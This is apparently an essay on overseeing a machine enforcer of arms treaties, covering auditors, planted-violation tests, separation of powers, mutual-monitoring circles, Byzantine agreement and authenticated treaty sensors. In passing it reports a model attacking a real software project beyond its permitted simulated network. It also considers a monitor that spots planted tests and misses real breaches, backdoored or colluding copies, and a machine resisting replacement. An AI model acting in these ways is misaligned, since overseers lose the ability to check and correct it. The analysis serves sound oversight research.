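Six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors would add an outside layer of oversight. The commitment is part of a September accord with the White House. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the approach self-regulatory.

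A law signed in July makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer can't abandon such an audit just because it has become inconvenient.

In both company accounting and the White House accord, the auditor's client is the company it audits, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Accounting offsets this with a legal duty to have an audit, detailed standards and a regulator that inspects the auditors. The accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors and for internal safety teams, control standards and reviews by company boards, but not for a regulator of auditors like the PCAOB.

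AI auditors also need skills that may not yet exist. An accountant can compare a company's stated cash with its bank's records, but there is no comparable record of a model's aims. A foreign government would have to trust the auditor's methods and its independence from both the company and the US government. These audits might still help a future treaty by training people and establishing methods that several governments could later use together.

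### Secret tests for the monitor

With either kind of audit, it is still unclear what makes the monitor do its job when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what it saw. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposed that the person in charge occasionally tell a worker, in secret, to break the rules. The monitor does not know when this will happen, but its pay depends on whether its reports match the secret instructions, so it can do well only by looking.

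A simplified example shows the cost. Suppose an inspection takes $50 worth of effort and the employer plants a violation in one visit out of a hundred. An inspector who stays at home and reports that all is well is right 99% of the time. To make inspecting worthwhile, the employer must pay at least $5,000 for each planted violation the inspector finds, since a 1% chance of $5,000 is worth $50. The employer would also need a penalty for false alarms, or the inspector could stay at home and report a violation every time.

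If the employer plants fewer violations, workers obey the rules more of the time, but the reward must rise. If it planted a violation at one visit in ten thousand, the reward would be $500,000. Economists call this *virtual enforcement*, because the employer can get as close as it likes to full compliance without reaching it. Everyone still relies on the employer, as the last guard, to keep the secret and pay the reward.

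Strulovici (2021) is more pessimistic in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. He finds that if guards have no ethical motives and can strike corrupt bargains with their neighbours in the chain, nobody will guard the guardians unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

Money would not motivate a machine monitor, but developers could plant violations in its training and reward it with higher scores for finding them. Scores given after deployment would not change a monitor with fixed weights, and would influence its choices only if it cared about its record or about being replaced. Rahman's method also depends on the monitor being unable to tell planted violations from real ones, and some current models are good at spotting tests. A machine that learned to recognise planted violations could get a perfect score while missing real breaches.

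Planted violations would show what the machine overlooks, so they would be useful even if it did not respond to incentives. They would also help keep its human overseers alert, since people respond to rewards and get bored. For example, the treaty's managers could secretly add a few unjustified strike requests to a review panel's queue and check whether the panel rejects them.

Testing the machine with planted violations is riskier in a missile treaty than in a factory. A planted launcher could provoke a real strike, so the testers would have to feed false data to a copy of the system or disconnect the weapons first, and the machine might detect either. Somebody must also know in advance which violations are tests. A government with that role could build a real launcher and, if the machine detected it, claim it was part of the test.

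## Separation of powers

A government would find that trick harder to pull off if one office planted the test launchers, a second kept a sealed list of them and a third controlled the weapons. Political theorists call this a separation of powers, which divides tasks such as detecting, judging and acting among different bodies so that no guard controls enough of the job to abuse it alone. If it works, the chain of guards can end in several bodies with limited powers instead of one trusted with everything.

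Dividing tasks among separate bodies does not by itself enable any of them to stop another. Suppose a missile treaty gives one agency the satellites, a court the power to rule on breaches and a separate force the armed drones. If the force attacks without a ruling, the court can call the attack illegal, but it cannot ground the drones. The court would have a check on the force if each drone needed a code from the court to fly. The check would be mutual if the force could also stop the court from abusing its codes.

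Some ways of dividing the work among machines don't make them check each other. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* mentions a version with three separate systems, which guard against biological threats, block unsafe AI and negotiate between countries to prevent war. Each would be the last guard in its own field, so states would have to trust three machines instead of one.

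### Montesquieu's reason for dividing power

The classic case for dividing power is in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), by the French judge and philosopher Montesquieu. Book 11 starts from the observation that people with power tend to abuse it and push it as far as it will go. Montesquieu says that even virtue needs limits, and he wants a constitution in which "power should be a check to power".

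Montesquieu distinguishes the powers to make laws, to carry out public decisions such as war and peace, and to judge crimes and disputes. He worries about one body holding more than one of these powers. A ruler who made and executed the laws could write an oppressive law knowing that he would decide how to apply it. A judge who also made the laws could decide cases however he liked. In a missile treaty, a body that both defined "launcher" and flew the drones could word the definition to include a rival's trucks and exclude its own.

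Montesquieu also cared about how separate bodies could stop one another. He distinguished the power of resolving, which is making a decision or amending someone else's, from the power of rejecting, which is only annulling someone else's decision. His king cannot make laws but can reject them. Without that power, the legislature would soon strip the king of his other powers.

Montesquieu, however, did not want the legislature to be able to stop the king from acting. He thought it should examine afterwards how the king had carried out the laws, and be able to punish his ministers. He reasoned that executive action is often brief and urgent, and that it "has its natural limits". A machine enforcer with its own weapons has few such limits, so Montesquieu's reasoning supports giving somebody the power to reject its actions beforehand.

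### Madison on means and motives

In newspaper essays defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison considered how to make a separation of powers last. He argues in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that written limits on each branch, which he calls "parchment barriers", do not hold by themselves.

One of Madison's examples is Virginia, whose constitution barred anyone from exercising more than one of the three powers at a time. But the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them also for their jobs. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who reported that the legislature often decided matters that belonged in court and had got into the habit of directing the executive. The other branches could not resist effectively, because the legislature could turn its decisions into laws that bound them.

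Pennsylvania had something closer to a guard over the guards. Every seven years its voters elected a council of censors to review whether the legislature and the executive had followed the constitution. The council that met in 1783 and 1784 found, after the fact, that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and taken over executive powers.

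Madison thought the legislature was the branch most likely to overreach, partly because its powers were the hardest to define. It could hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure, whereas a judge or governor who overstepped would be easy to catch. In a machine enforcer, overreach would likewise be hardest to detect in the part with the broadest instructions. A system ordered to prevent extortion could extend its reach less noticeably than one ordered to disable a listed launcher.

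*The Federalist 51* (1788) sets out Madison's remedy. Each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. Each branch also needs "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. A veto is one such means, and ambition is the motive. Officials who enjoy their power will defend the office that gives it to them, and the public benefits even if none of them is public-spirited.

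Madison admitted that the branches cannot all defend themselves equally well. He wanted to weaken the legislature by splitting it into two houses, and he doubted that an absolute veto would be enough to protect the executive. A president might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

Madison called the checks between branches "auxiliary precautions" because the main control on a government was its dependence on the people. If all the branches went wrong together, the voters could eventually replace them. He also considered protecting minorities with a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but thought this precarious because that power might side with the majority in an injustice or turn against everybody. A machine enforcer that answered to no state would be such a power.

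### When division helps and when it hurts

Two centuries later, the economists Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) put part of Madison's argument into a mathematical model in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. In the model, officials want to use public money for their own ends, and voters can punish them only by refusing to re-elect them. Separation protects the voters if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and policy needs the agreement of both.

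A simplified example shows why. Suppose an official can raise up to $100 million in taxes and could steal all of it, but would then lose a job worth $60 million to him. The least theft that voters must put up with is:

tax revenue − value of keeping the job

Here the voters must let the official keep $40 million. If they allowed him less, he would do better to take the whole $100 million and leave. Now suppose a separate assembly sets the taxes. The voters want $50 million of public services, so they re-elect the assembly only if it raises exactly that amount. The official can then steal at most $50 million, which is less than the job is worth to him, so he provides the services.

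The protection depends on both conditions. If the official could raise taxes without the assembly's consent, he could again steal $100 million. If the assembly's members took a share of whatever he stole, they might prefer high taxes and their share to being re-elected.

Dividing power badly can leave voters worse off than not dividing it. *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), a companion paper by the same economists, describes a "common pool" problem. If two bodies can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, neither gains much by holding back, because the other can take whatever it leaves. Two machines that could each order a strike alone would also be worse than one, because a state would be exposed to the mistakes of both.

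In the model, separation also helps voters find out what officials know. When two bodies have opposed interests, one may gain by revealing what the other would rather hide. Under a treaty, for instance, a verifying agency might publish doubts that the deciding agency left out of its report.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) argues that checks that keep a president from profiting from office also make the president cheaper for a rich elite to bribe. The paper offers this as a reason why large majorities in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia voted for constitutions that strengthened their presidents. Similarly, if small states expected a great power to capture the body that could block the enforcing machine, they might prefer a machine that nobody could block.

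### When one party holds two branches

Madison expected officials to identify with their offices. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that party loyalty can overwhelm that identification. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, its members in Congress have little reason to check a president whose success helps them. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, an account of the article, a single party has controlled the US government more often than not since 1832.

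Levinson and Pildes do not expect courts to provide the missing check. Judges generally uphold a president's actions if Congress has authorised them or accepted them without objection. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the authorisation of military force Congress passed in September 2001 was enough to justify military detentions. Courts are therefore most independent when Congress and the president already disagree and a check from the courts is least needed. The article proposes, among other things, giving the minority party powers of investigation while its opponents control both branches.

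The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought it might overstate its case in places. He cited Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried, with little success, to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. Gregory Elinson, a later critic, observes that even opposition majorities have not mounted a sustained defence of Congress, and argues that disagreements within parties matter more than which party holds which branch.

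Creating two offices does not guarantee that they will have different interests. States that divided a machine enforcer into parts would need to know who was behind each part as well as what it did.

### Dividing a machine enforcer in three

Neyman suggests a version of his night-watchman modelled on the three branches of the American government. One system would decide what to do to keep the peace, a second would verify that the action was within the watchman's limits, and a third would carry it out. Suppose the weapons have a lock, so that they fire only at targets that both the deciding and the verifying systems have approved. The table shows what could happen if one of the three systems went wrong.

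| Faulty system | What it does | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Orders an attack on a legal launcher | The verifying system, if it has its own evidence |
| Deciding | Ignores an illegal launcher | Nothing |
| Verifying | Approves every attack | Only the deciding system's restraint |
| Verifying | Blocks every attack | Nothing |
| Acting | Attacks without approval | The lock on the weapons |
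| Acting | Refuses to attack | Nothing |

This division protects states from unjustified attacks much better than it protects them from states that cheat, because any one of the three systems can block enforcement. It makes sense if the states fear the machine more than they fear one another's missiles.

The protection depends heavily on the lock. Without it, the acting system could ignore the division of powers, since it holds all the weapons. The verifying system also needs its own source of information. If it only checks whether an attack would be lawful given what the deciding system has reported, it will approve an attack based on a false report of an illegal launcher.

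Madison also thought each branch needs a motive to check the others. A judge who lets a president ignore the court loses power and standing, but a machine has no career to protect. This may not matter for simple limits. A fuse needs no motive to break a circuit, and a short program could likewise block every attack outside a certain region.

But a limit that needs interpretation requires a verifier that looks hard for reasons to refuse. Developers could try to train one by rewarding it for each unjustified attack it catches, while rewarding the deciding system for each breach it finds. The two systems would have opposed aims, like the two bodies in the economists' model. Once training ended, though, the states would be relying on the verifier to keep looking for reasons to refuse. They would be trusting its character, as they would with a last guard, although in a narrower respect.

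Giving the machines the motive Madison relied on would be risky. A machine that wanted power and defended its own jurisdiction might also resist when the states tried to change its instructions or replace it. Rival governments could supply the motive instead if each ran one of the systems. Safety would then depend more on the rivalry between the governments than on the division of tasks.

### Three copies, or three models from one developer

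If all three systems were copies of one model, they would resemble the government of Venice as Montesquieu described it. Separate bodies made the laws, executed them and judged cases, but all their members came from the same nobility, so the bodies formed "almost one and the same power". He acknowledged that the number of members sometimes moderated this power, because the nobles did not always want the same thing. Copies of one model would have fewer such disagreements to moderate them.

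Some of the division would survive because the copies could have different instructions, data and permissions. If a hostile state fed false images to the deciding copy alone, the verifying copy might detect the discrepancy using its own satellites, and the lock would still keep the acting copy from firing without approval.

If copies of one model decided on, verified and carried out enforcement, the states would lose most of their protection against a shared failure, in which one flaw defeats several guards at once. For example, if the model tended to misclassify data centres that serve both hospitals and an army, the deciding copy would order an attack on such a centre, the verifying copy would make the same error and approve it, and the acting copy would carry it out.

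Three different models from one developer would be less alike, but the same company would have appointed them all. Madison accepted that every branch should draw its authority from the same source, the people, but he wanted appointments to go through separate channels that had no communication with each other. A developer with one management and one body of training data has only one channel, which puts it in a position like that of a political party that controls two branches of government.

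Madison relaxed his rule of independent appointment for judges, because permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. States could imitate this by taking the finished verifier away from its developer and forbidding further updates, which would keep the developer from altering it later. But a backdoor planted during training would not fade with time as a judge's sense of dependence does. The ban would also stop anyone from repairing unintentional faults.

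Buying the three systems from developers in different countries would come closer to Madison's separate channels, but the machines themselves could still collude.

### Who settles a dispute between the branches?

Hobbes objected that divided powers would quarrel with nobody to judge between them. In Neyman's three-part version, a rule could replace the judge by keeping the weapons locked whenever the deciding and verifying systems disagree. Montesquieu similarly expected that powers able to block one another would tend towards inaction, but he thought events would force them to act together.

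A rule that the guards do nothing when they disagree works only where inaction is acceptable. Under a missile treaty, deadlock helps the state that is cheating. The rule also fails if each guard claims the right to act against the other. Neyman imagines an American watchman that wants to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a Chinese watchman that wants to stop the American one from intervening. Doing nothing doesn't settle their dispute, because they disagree about whether to stop the invasion or the intervention. Neyman leaves open how they would resolve it.

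International enforcement has no supreme judge either, and there have been serious disputes over who may overrule whom. Two of these disputes can be used to test Hobbes's claim.

### Lockerbie

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya refused, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to protect it from American and British pressure. Libya argued that the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against aircraft, allowed it to try the suspects itself.

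The Court finished its hearings on interim protection on 28 March. Three days later the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 748* (1992) by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution ordered Libya to comply "without any further delay" and imposed sanctions from 15 April, to last until the Council decided that Libya had complied. Britain and the United States, the accusers, both voted for it. The Council was making the rule, judging whether Libya had met it and ordering the penalty, which combined powers that Montesquieu had argued should be separate.

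On 14 April 1992 the International Court of Justice declined, by 11 votes to 5, to grant Libya interim protection in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*. It reasoned that UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and that on a first view of the case this duty overrode any rights Libya had under the convention. It did not rule on whether the Council had exceeded its powers.

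Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, saw a parallel with *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the US Supreme Court refused to help the man who had asked for its protection but established that courts could strike down unconstitutional laws. Franck argued that the UN Charter, like a constitution, gives the Security Council certain listed powers and so implies that it has no others. It is less clear whether the International Court of Justice may decide when the Council has exceeded its powers.

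The Court never settled this. In 1998 it found that it had jurisdiction over Libya's case, which, according to Zubel's *The Lockerbie Controversy*, set the two UN bodies on a collision course. But the political dispute ended before the Court decided the case. In June that year the Organization of African Unity decided that its members would stop observing the sanctions unless Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments proposed a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, the Council suspended the sanctions, and the Scottish court convicted one of the men in 2001. The parties dropped the case at the International Court of Justice in 2003.

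This gives Hobbes some support. When the Court and the Council seemed about to clash, the Council, which could impose sanctions, got its way and the judges avoided a confrontation. But nobody established that the Council was the supreme judge of its own powers, and the UN carried on for more than a decade without settling the question. The Council's power was also limited in practice because it relied on other countries to apply its sanctions. The African states' threat was only one of several pressures for a compromise, but they could make it without having any authority over the Council.

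### Kadi

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through its own regulation. Neither the committee nor the EU gave him a hearing or showed him the evidence. A lower EU court rejected his challenge in 2005, largely because it thought it had almost no power to review what the Security Council had required.

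The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this in September 2008. It annulled the EU regulation as far as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to have a court review the freeze and to own property. The judges said they were reviewing only the EU's measure, not the UN's. They held that no international agreement could release the EU from its own constitutional principles. They left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

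The judgment gave the court no authority over the Security Council. Kadi remained on the UN list, and EU countries still had a duty under the UN Charter to freeze his assets. But a listing has no practical effect until somebody blocks a bank account, and the court could control the law under which European banks did so.

The EU court also had the means and motive that Madison thought a branch needed to resist the other branches. It could annul EU law, and its judges had a motive to defend their own legal order. The Security Council had no part in appointing them.

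The EU put Kadi back on its own list in November 2008, after sending him a short summary of the reasons. In December 2009, under pressure from the European court's judgment and other legal challenges, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after an ombudsperson's review, and in July 2013 the European court ruled in his favour again.

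This dispute ended without a supreme judge. The European court had the final say on EU law and the Council on its own list, and the Council changed its procedure, which made further clashes less likely. The Council did not accept the court as its overseer, and the ombudsperson has no power over the Council's other sanctions lists. Hobbes could fairly object that Kadi spent eleven years on the list, partly because nobody had the authority to settle the matter sooner, but the dispute led to nothing like the war he expected divided powers to produce.

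In both disputes, the Council's orders had to pass through governments, courts, airlines and banks before they could hurt anyone. A machine that decided, verified and acted by itself would have no such intermediaries. Designers could keep some of them for reversible measures. For example, national authorities could be the ones to freeze assets, so that national courts could review the order. If the order were to attack a launcher, a guard with the power to refuse it would have to do so in the minutes before the attack.

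## Guards who check one another

A guard with the power to refuse an order can misuse that power, so somebody has to watch it too. A new overseer would also need watching. States could instead have the existing guards check one another, so that each guard is watched.

Hurwicz describes three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He says the circle works if watching a guard makes it honest. This condition is demanding, because guard 2 has to notice when guard 1 steals, be willing to act, and be able to stop the theft or make it unprofitable.

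Each guard in a circle also has to follow what all the others do. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) points out in *Fundamental theory of institutions* that when one guard monitors another, the conduct it judges includes the other's own monitoring. Guard 3 cannot tell whether guard 2 is doing its job without knowing what guard 1 has done, and so on around the circle. Myerson thinks the guards must to some extent judge one another collectively. If one of them is an advanced machine, all the others need to understand it well enough to judge it.

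### Moves outside the rules

Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves the rules allow, from the "true game", which also contains the illegal moves players could make. Myerson gives the example of chess, where the true game includes reaching across the board at any time and grabbing the opponent's king.

Hurwicz uses this distinction to dispute the claim that some arrangements enforce themselves. A Nash equilibrium may seem to need no enforcement, because no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, but Hurwicz replies that this covers only legal strategies. Suppose guard 2 may either report a theft or certify that there was none, and earns a bonus for accuracy. Honesty is its best legal move, but it might do better by taking half the treasure or breaking into guard 3's computer.

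When human guards check one another, the people who design the arrangement can list from experience most of the ways a guard might break the rules, but machines may find others. In the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, the permitted activity was limited to a simulated network, but Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project.

A strict standard of enforcement requires that obeying the rules be each guard's best choice whatever the others do. Hurwicz considers this too demanding, because even a normally law-abiding person may lose by obeying when everyone else cheats. Myerson suggests requiring only that obedience be the best choice for a guard who expects the others to obey.

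Many sets of rules can meet Myerson's standard. He observes that anyone could write a different constitution on a bigger piece of parchment, and that acting on it counts as treason only because other people accept the existing one. A circle of guards likewise depends on what its members expect of one another, and they may come to expect each other to neglect their duties.

### Punishing a guard that looks away

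Suppose a guard gains 5 points by abusing its power. The next guard in the circle can fine it 10 points, but the trouble of doing so reduces that guard's own score by 2. If that guard doesn't impose the fine, the one after it is supposed to fine it for failing to, and so on round the circle. The table shows what a guard can expect when it decides whether to fine an offender.

| What the guard expects | If it fines the offender | If it looks away |
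|---|---|---|
| The next guard will fine it for looking away | −2 | −10 |
| The next guard will also look away | −2 | 0 |

In the first row, the guard does better by imposing the fine. The next guard faces the same choice, so its threat is believable. Nobody abuses power, because doing so would gain them 5 but bring a fine of 10. Three guards are enough to make all the threats needed, and they never have to carry them out.

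This works only if the guards care about the future and don't know when their work will end. If they knew which round was the last, the guard in that round could look away without fear of a fine. The guard before it would foresee this and look away too, and so would every earlier guard, back to the first.

The economist Dilip Abreu proved a general result of this kind in 1988. If players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain a pattern of conduct through threats, they can do it with one normal plan and one punishment plan for each player. Anyone who departs from the current plan, including by failing to punish, triggers the plan that punishes them. Three guards therefore need only four plans.

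The second row of the table is just as stable. If every guard expects the others to ignore abuse, a guard who imposes a fine loses 2 points and achieves nothing. All the guards abuse their power, and none can do better by reforming alone. The same rules can therefore produce either an honest circle of guards or a corrupt one.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the word "metanorm" for a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. In simulations he published in 1986, twenty players adopted more successful strategies over a hundred generations. When players punished only cheats, the willingness to punish often died out because punishers lost points each time. When they also punished those who let cheats off, cheating became rare in all five runs. But José Galán and Luis Izquierdo reported in 2005 that running the model for longer or slightly changing its settings could produce the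 opposite result. A metanorm can help guards who check one another stay honest, but it may not last.

Guards also need something to lose. Myerson uses a model by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, in which an official stays honest if discovery would cost at least:

gain from abuse ÷ chance of discovery

An official who could take a $1 million bribe with a 10% chance of discovery would need to have $10 million at stake to be deterred. Rewards on that scale could tempt whoever controls the post to convict an honest official and sell the job to someone else.

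Myerson's solution is for powerful officials to put one another on trial in front of the whole group. If the group convicts somebody unfairly, its members may stop trusting one another and start abusing their own powers, which would put all their privileges at risk. He assumes that a group that broke up would soon lose power to a rival, but a circle of machines with a monopoly on force would have no rival. Myerson's arrangement also gives members no reason to treat outsiders fairly.

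### Groups that police themselves

*Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1991), a conference paper, notes that people who share a fishery, pasture or irrigation system have repeatedly organised themselves to monitor one another and punish those who break their agreements, without relying on an outside authority. This is some evidence against Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.

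Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied this in a laboratory. In the main version of the experiment, each of eight players received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a safe investment and a shared resource. The shared resource paid less per token as the group put more into it, so each player could gain by overusing it at the others' expense. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both. The table shows what share of the maximum possible gain from the shared resource the groups achieved on average.

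| What the players could do | Share of possible gain | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion reduced overuse, but they cost so much that the players ended up worse off than with no fines. Some players also seem to have fined others out of revenge. The groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best and spent little on punishment. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not fully explain their success.

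If armed guards had no shared understanding of what counts as an offence, the losses would be worse than the tokens wasted in the laboratory. The experimenters also deducted every fine themselves, so no player could refuse to pay or attack the person who had imposed it. The groups policed themselves but relied on an outside authority to enforce the penalties, and guards who control missiles would have no such authority behind them.

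### How many liars a group can survive

Before guards can punish abuse, they must agree on what happened. They may have to rely on one another's reports, some of which may be lies. Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked out how many faulty members a group can have and still reach agreement in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). They were studying computers that have to agree on values such as a sensor reading. NASA and an American missile defence programme funded the work.

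Suppose guards A, B and C must decide whether a state has an illegal launcher. C, a traitor, inspects the site, then tells A that there is a launcher and B that there isn't. When A and B tell each other what C said, A learns that B or C is lying but cannot tell which, because an honest C and a lying B would have sent A the same messages. B has the same problem, so A may decide to attack while B decides not to, although both are honest.

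A fourth guard, D, solves the problem. A, B and D tell one another what C told them, and each accepts the answer given by most of the three reports. If C gave different answers to different guards, the three honest guards still compare the same set of answers and reach the same conclusion. If C is honest and D lies about what C said, A and B each have two true reports and one false one.

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them are traitors, so it takes at least seven guards to withstand two traitors and ten to withstand three. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed a system of three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them.

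*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) restates the problem as one about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors. Even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, they need as many loyal colleagues as they would to agree exactly.

Digital signatures make the problem much easier. A signature is a code that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. If C signs two contradictory reports, A and B can compare them and see that C lied, and B cannot forge a report from C. Honest guards can then agree on what each guard reported, however many traitors there are. But if they vote on what to do, they still need to outnumber the traitors, so surviving *f* traitors takes 2*f* + 1 guards, or three guards for one traitor.

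Both formulas assume a known limit on the number of traitors. A group of four that relies on unsigned messages loses its guarantee if two members are traitors, and it may be unable to tell that this has happened. The limit is especially hard to set for machines. If all four guards are copies of a model with the same backdoor, triggering it could turn all four into traitors at once.

The generals also need messages to arrive intact, to know who sent each one and to notice when one is missing. A state that jammed communications during a crisis could violate these assumptions without corrupting any guard. Honest guards will also agree on a falsehood if they all see the same forged satellite image. Hurwicz's three guards can do better than A, B and C if each can directly observe what the next one is doing.

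### A seismic station for two rivals

Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a device that two hostile governments could both rely on. A proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests would have put seismic stations in the Soviet Union to detect explosions. The United States, as the monitor, would receive the readings, and the Soviet Union, as the host, would control the area around the stations.

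According to Gustavus Simmons (1988), in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the United States feared that the Soviets would forge the station's readings to hide a test, while the Soviets feared that the station would send out other information along with the readings. Encrypting everything would have made forgery very hard, but the Soviets could not have seen what was leaving their country. Sending everything openly would have reassured them but let them forge the data.

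Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972. The station would send its readings openly, followed by a short code computed from the whole message using a secret American key. If the hosts altered a reading, the code would no longer match. The United States would later give the hosts the key so they could repeat the calculation and confirm that the code contained no hidden message.

Both sides' confidence depended on the same mathematical problem. The hosts could forge a reading only by working out the key from earlier messages, and the Americans could hide something in the code only by finding a key that turned the reading into the code they wanted. Until the key arrived, the hosts had to trust that the code hid nothing. Changing the key often could shorten that wait to little more than the time of a satellite round trip.

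Public-key cryptography, which uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, meant the Soviets no longer had to wait to read the messages. The station would encrypt its readings with a key that only the United States knew, and the equipment would erase that key if tampered with. The Soviets would have the decrypting key, so they could read each message as it was sent, or even hold it back until they had read it.

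That left the problem of convincing anyone else. Since the United States could produce messages with its own key, the Soviets could dismiss evidence of a test as an American forgery. This would matter if the United States needed to persuade the United Nations, but not if it only wanted to decide for itself whether to leave the treaty.

The host, the monitor and a third party would each build their own encrypting equipment, and the readings would pass through all of it in turn. The designers rejected a single key to which all three would contribute, because the parties would still have had to trust the equipment that used it. With separate equipment, forging a message undetected would require every party to take part. If all the others conspired against the United States, it would still know which messages were genuine, but it could not prove this to anyone else.

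*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) states that each party in this scheme "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". This is true of the data once the station has recorded it, but the parties still have to trust several other things.

Guards who check one another have to trust the sensor's surroundings. The 1988 analysis assumes that the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data. A valid code proves that a reading came from the instrument, but the hosts might muffle an explosion before it reaches the sensor. Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a similar problem. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that they must be confident that the object is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the equipment measuring it.

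The monitor also has to trust that its key will stay secret in equipment on the host's territory. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, warn that a sophisticated adversary with physical access may well extract a key and then forge messages freely. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, describes a later Sandia design that numbers each message to reveal missing or repeated ones, and destroys the key if its enclosure detects tampering.

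Analysts in the international network that monitors nuclear tests check each station's data security and also compare its signals with those from the rest of the network, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). A forger who stole one station's key would therefore also have to produce a record consistent with what the other stations detected.

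The hosts have to trust that the mathematics does not allow hidden messages. The danger became clearer in 1978, when the United States considered a way for the Soviets to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recounts that the plan needed digital signatures, which led to the discovery of subliminal channels, which hide a message inside the signature itself. Ten bits can identify any one of 1,000 silos, so even a tiny hidden message could have revealed a missile's location.

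States could use similar stations to supply a machine enforcer with evidence. No single government could then feed it forged readings, as long as the keys stayed secret. Checking the enforcer's conclusions would be much harder. A host can compare a seismic reading with one from its own instrument, but it cannot so easily check why a model has classified a truck as a launcher.

The station also had no power to harm anyone, so parties who disagreed about its readings could argue for months while it went on recording. An enforcer's overseers would not have months to settle a disagreement.

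### An American watchman and a Chinese one

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that if the United States and China cannot agree on a single machine, each could build its own watchman as a check on the other. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world, including China.

If each government kept control of its own machine, the two governments and two machines would form a circle of four. The American government would control the machine that polices China, and the Chinese government would control the machine that polices the United States. Neither machine would be likely to ignore the rival country's breaches, so neglect would be less likely than in a circle made up of friends. But false accusations would be more likely, and a mistaken strike would look like an act of war because it would come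 from the rival's machine.

The watchmen would also have to remain about equally powerful. Each would need an exception to Neyman's rule against rival AIs of comparable power. If the American watchman improved itself faster, it might eventually be able to disable the Chinese one, leaving a single last guard under American control. Each side would therefore have to monitor the other's upgrades and be able to stop an upgrade before it gave the other side a decisive lead.

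Other countries would depend on two guards that might contradict each other. If the American guard reported a Chinese missile and the Chinese guard denied it, Brazil's government would know that one of them was wrong but not which. Signed readings from stations equipped by both powers and some neutral countries could settle many such disputes.

The two machine watchmen could agree on every fact about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and still be in dispute. Dividing the world between them doesn't help. The American watchman is responsible for China, so it has authority over the invasion. The Chinese watchman is responsible for the United States, so it can claim authority over an American intervention, and both would be acting within their mandates.

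If the American machine backs down, the invasion goes ahead, and if the Chinese one does, the intervention goes ahead. If neither does, they fight. Each government would want the other's machine to back down, so each would have a reason to build one that never did and to make sure its rival knew. That might work for one side, but if both did it, their machines would be bound to fight. The governments could settle the Taiwan question in the treaty, but they cannot foresee every such dispute.

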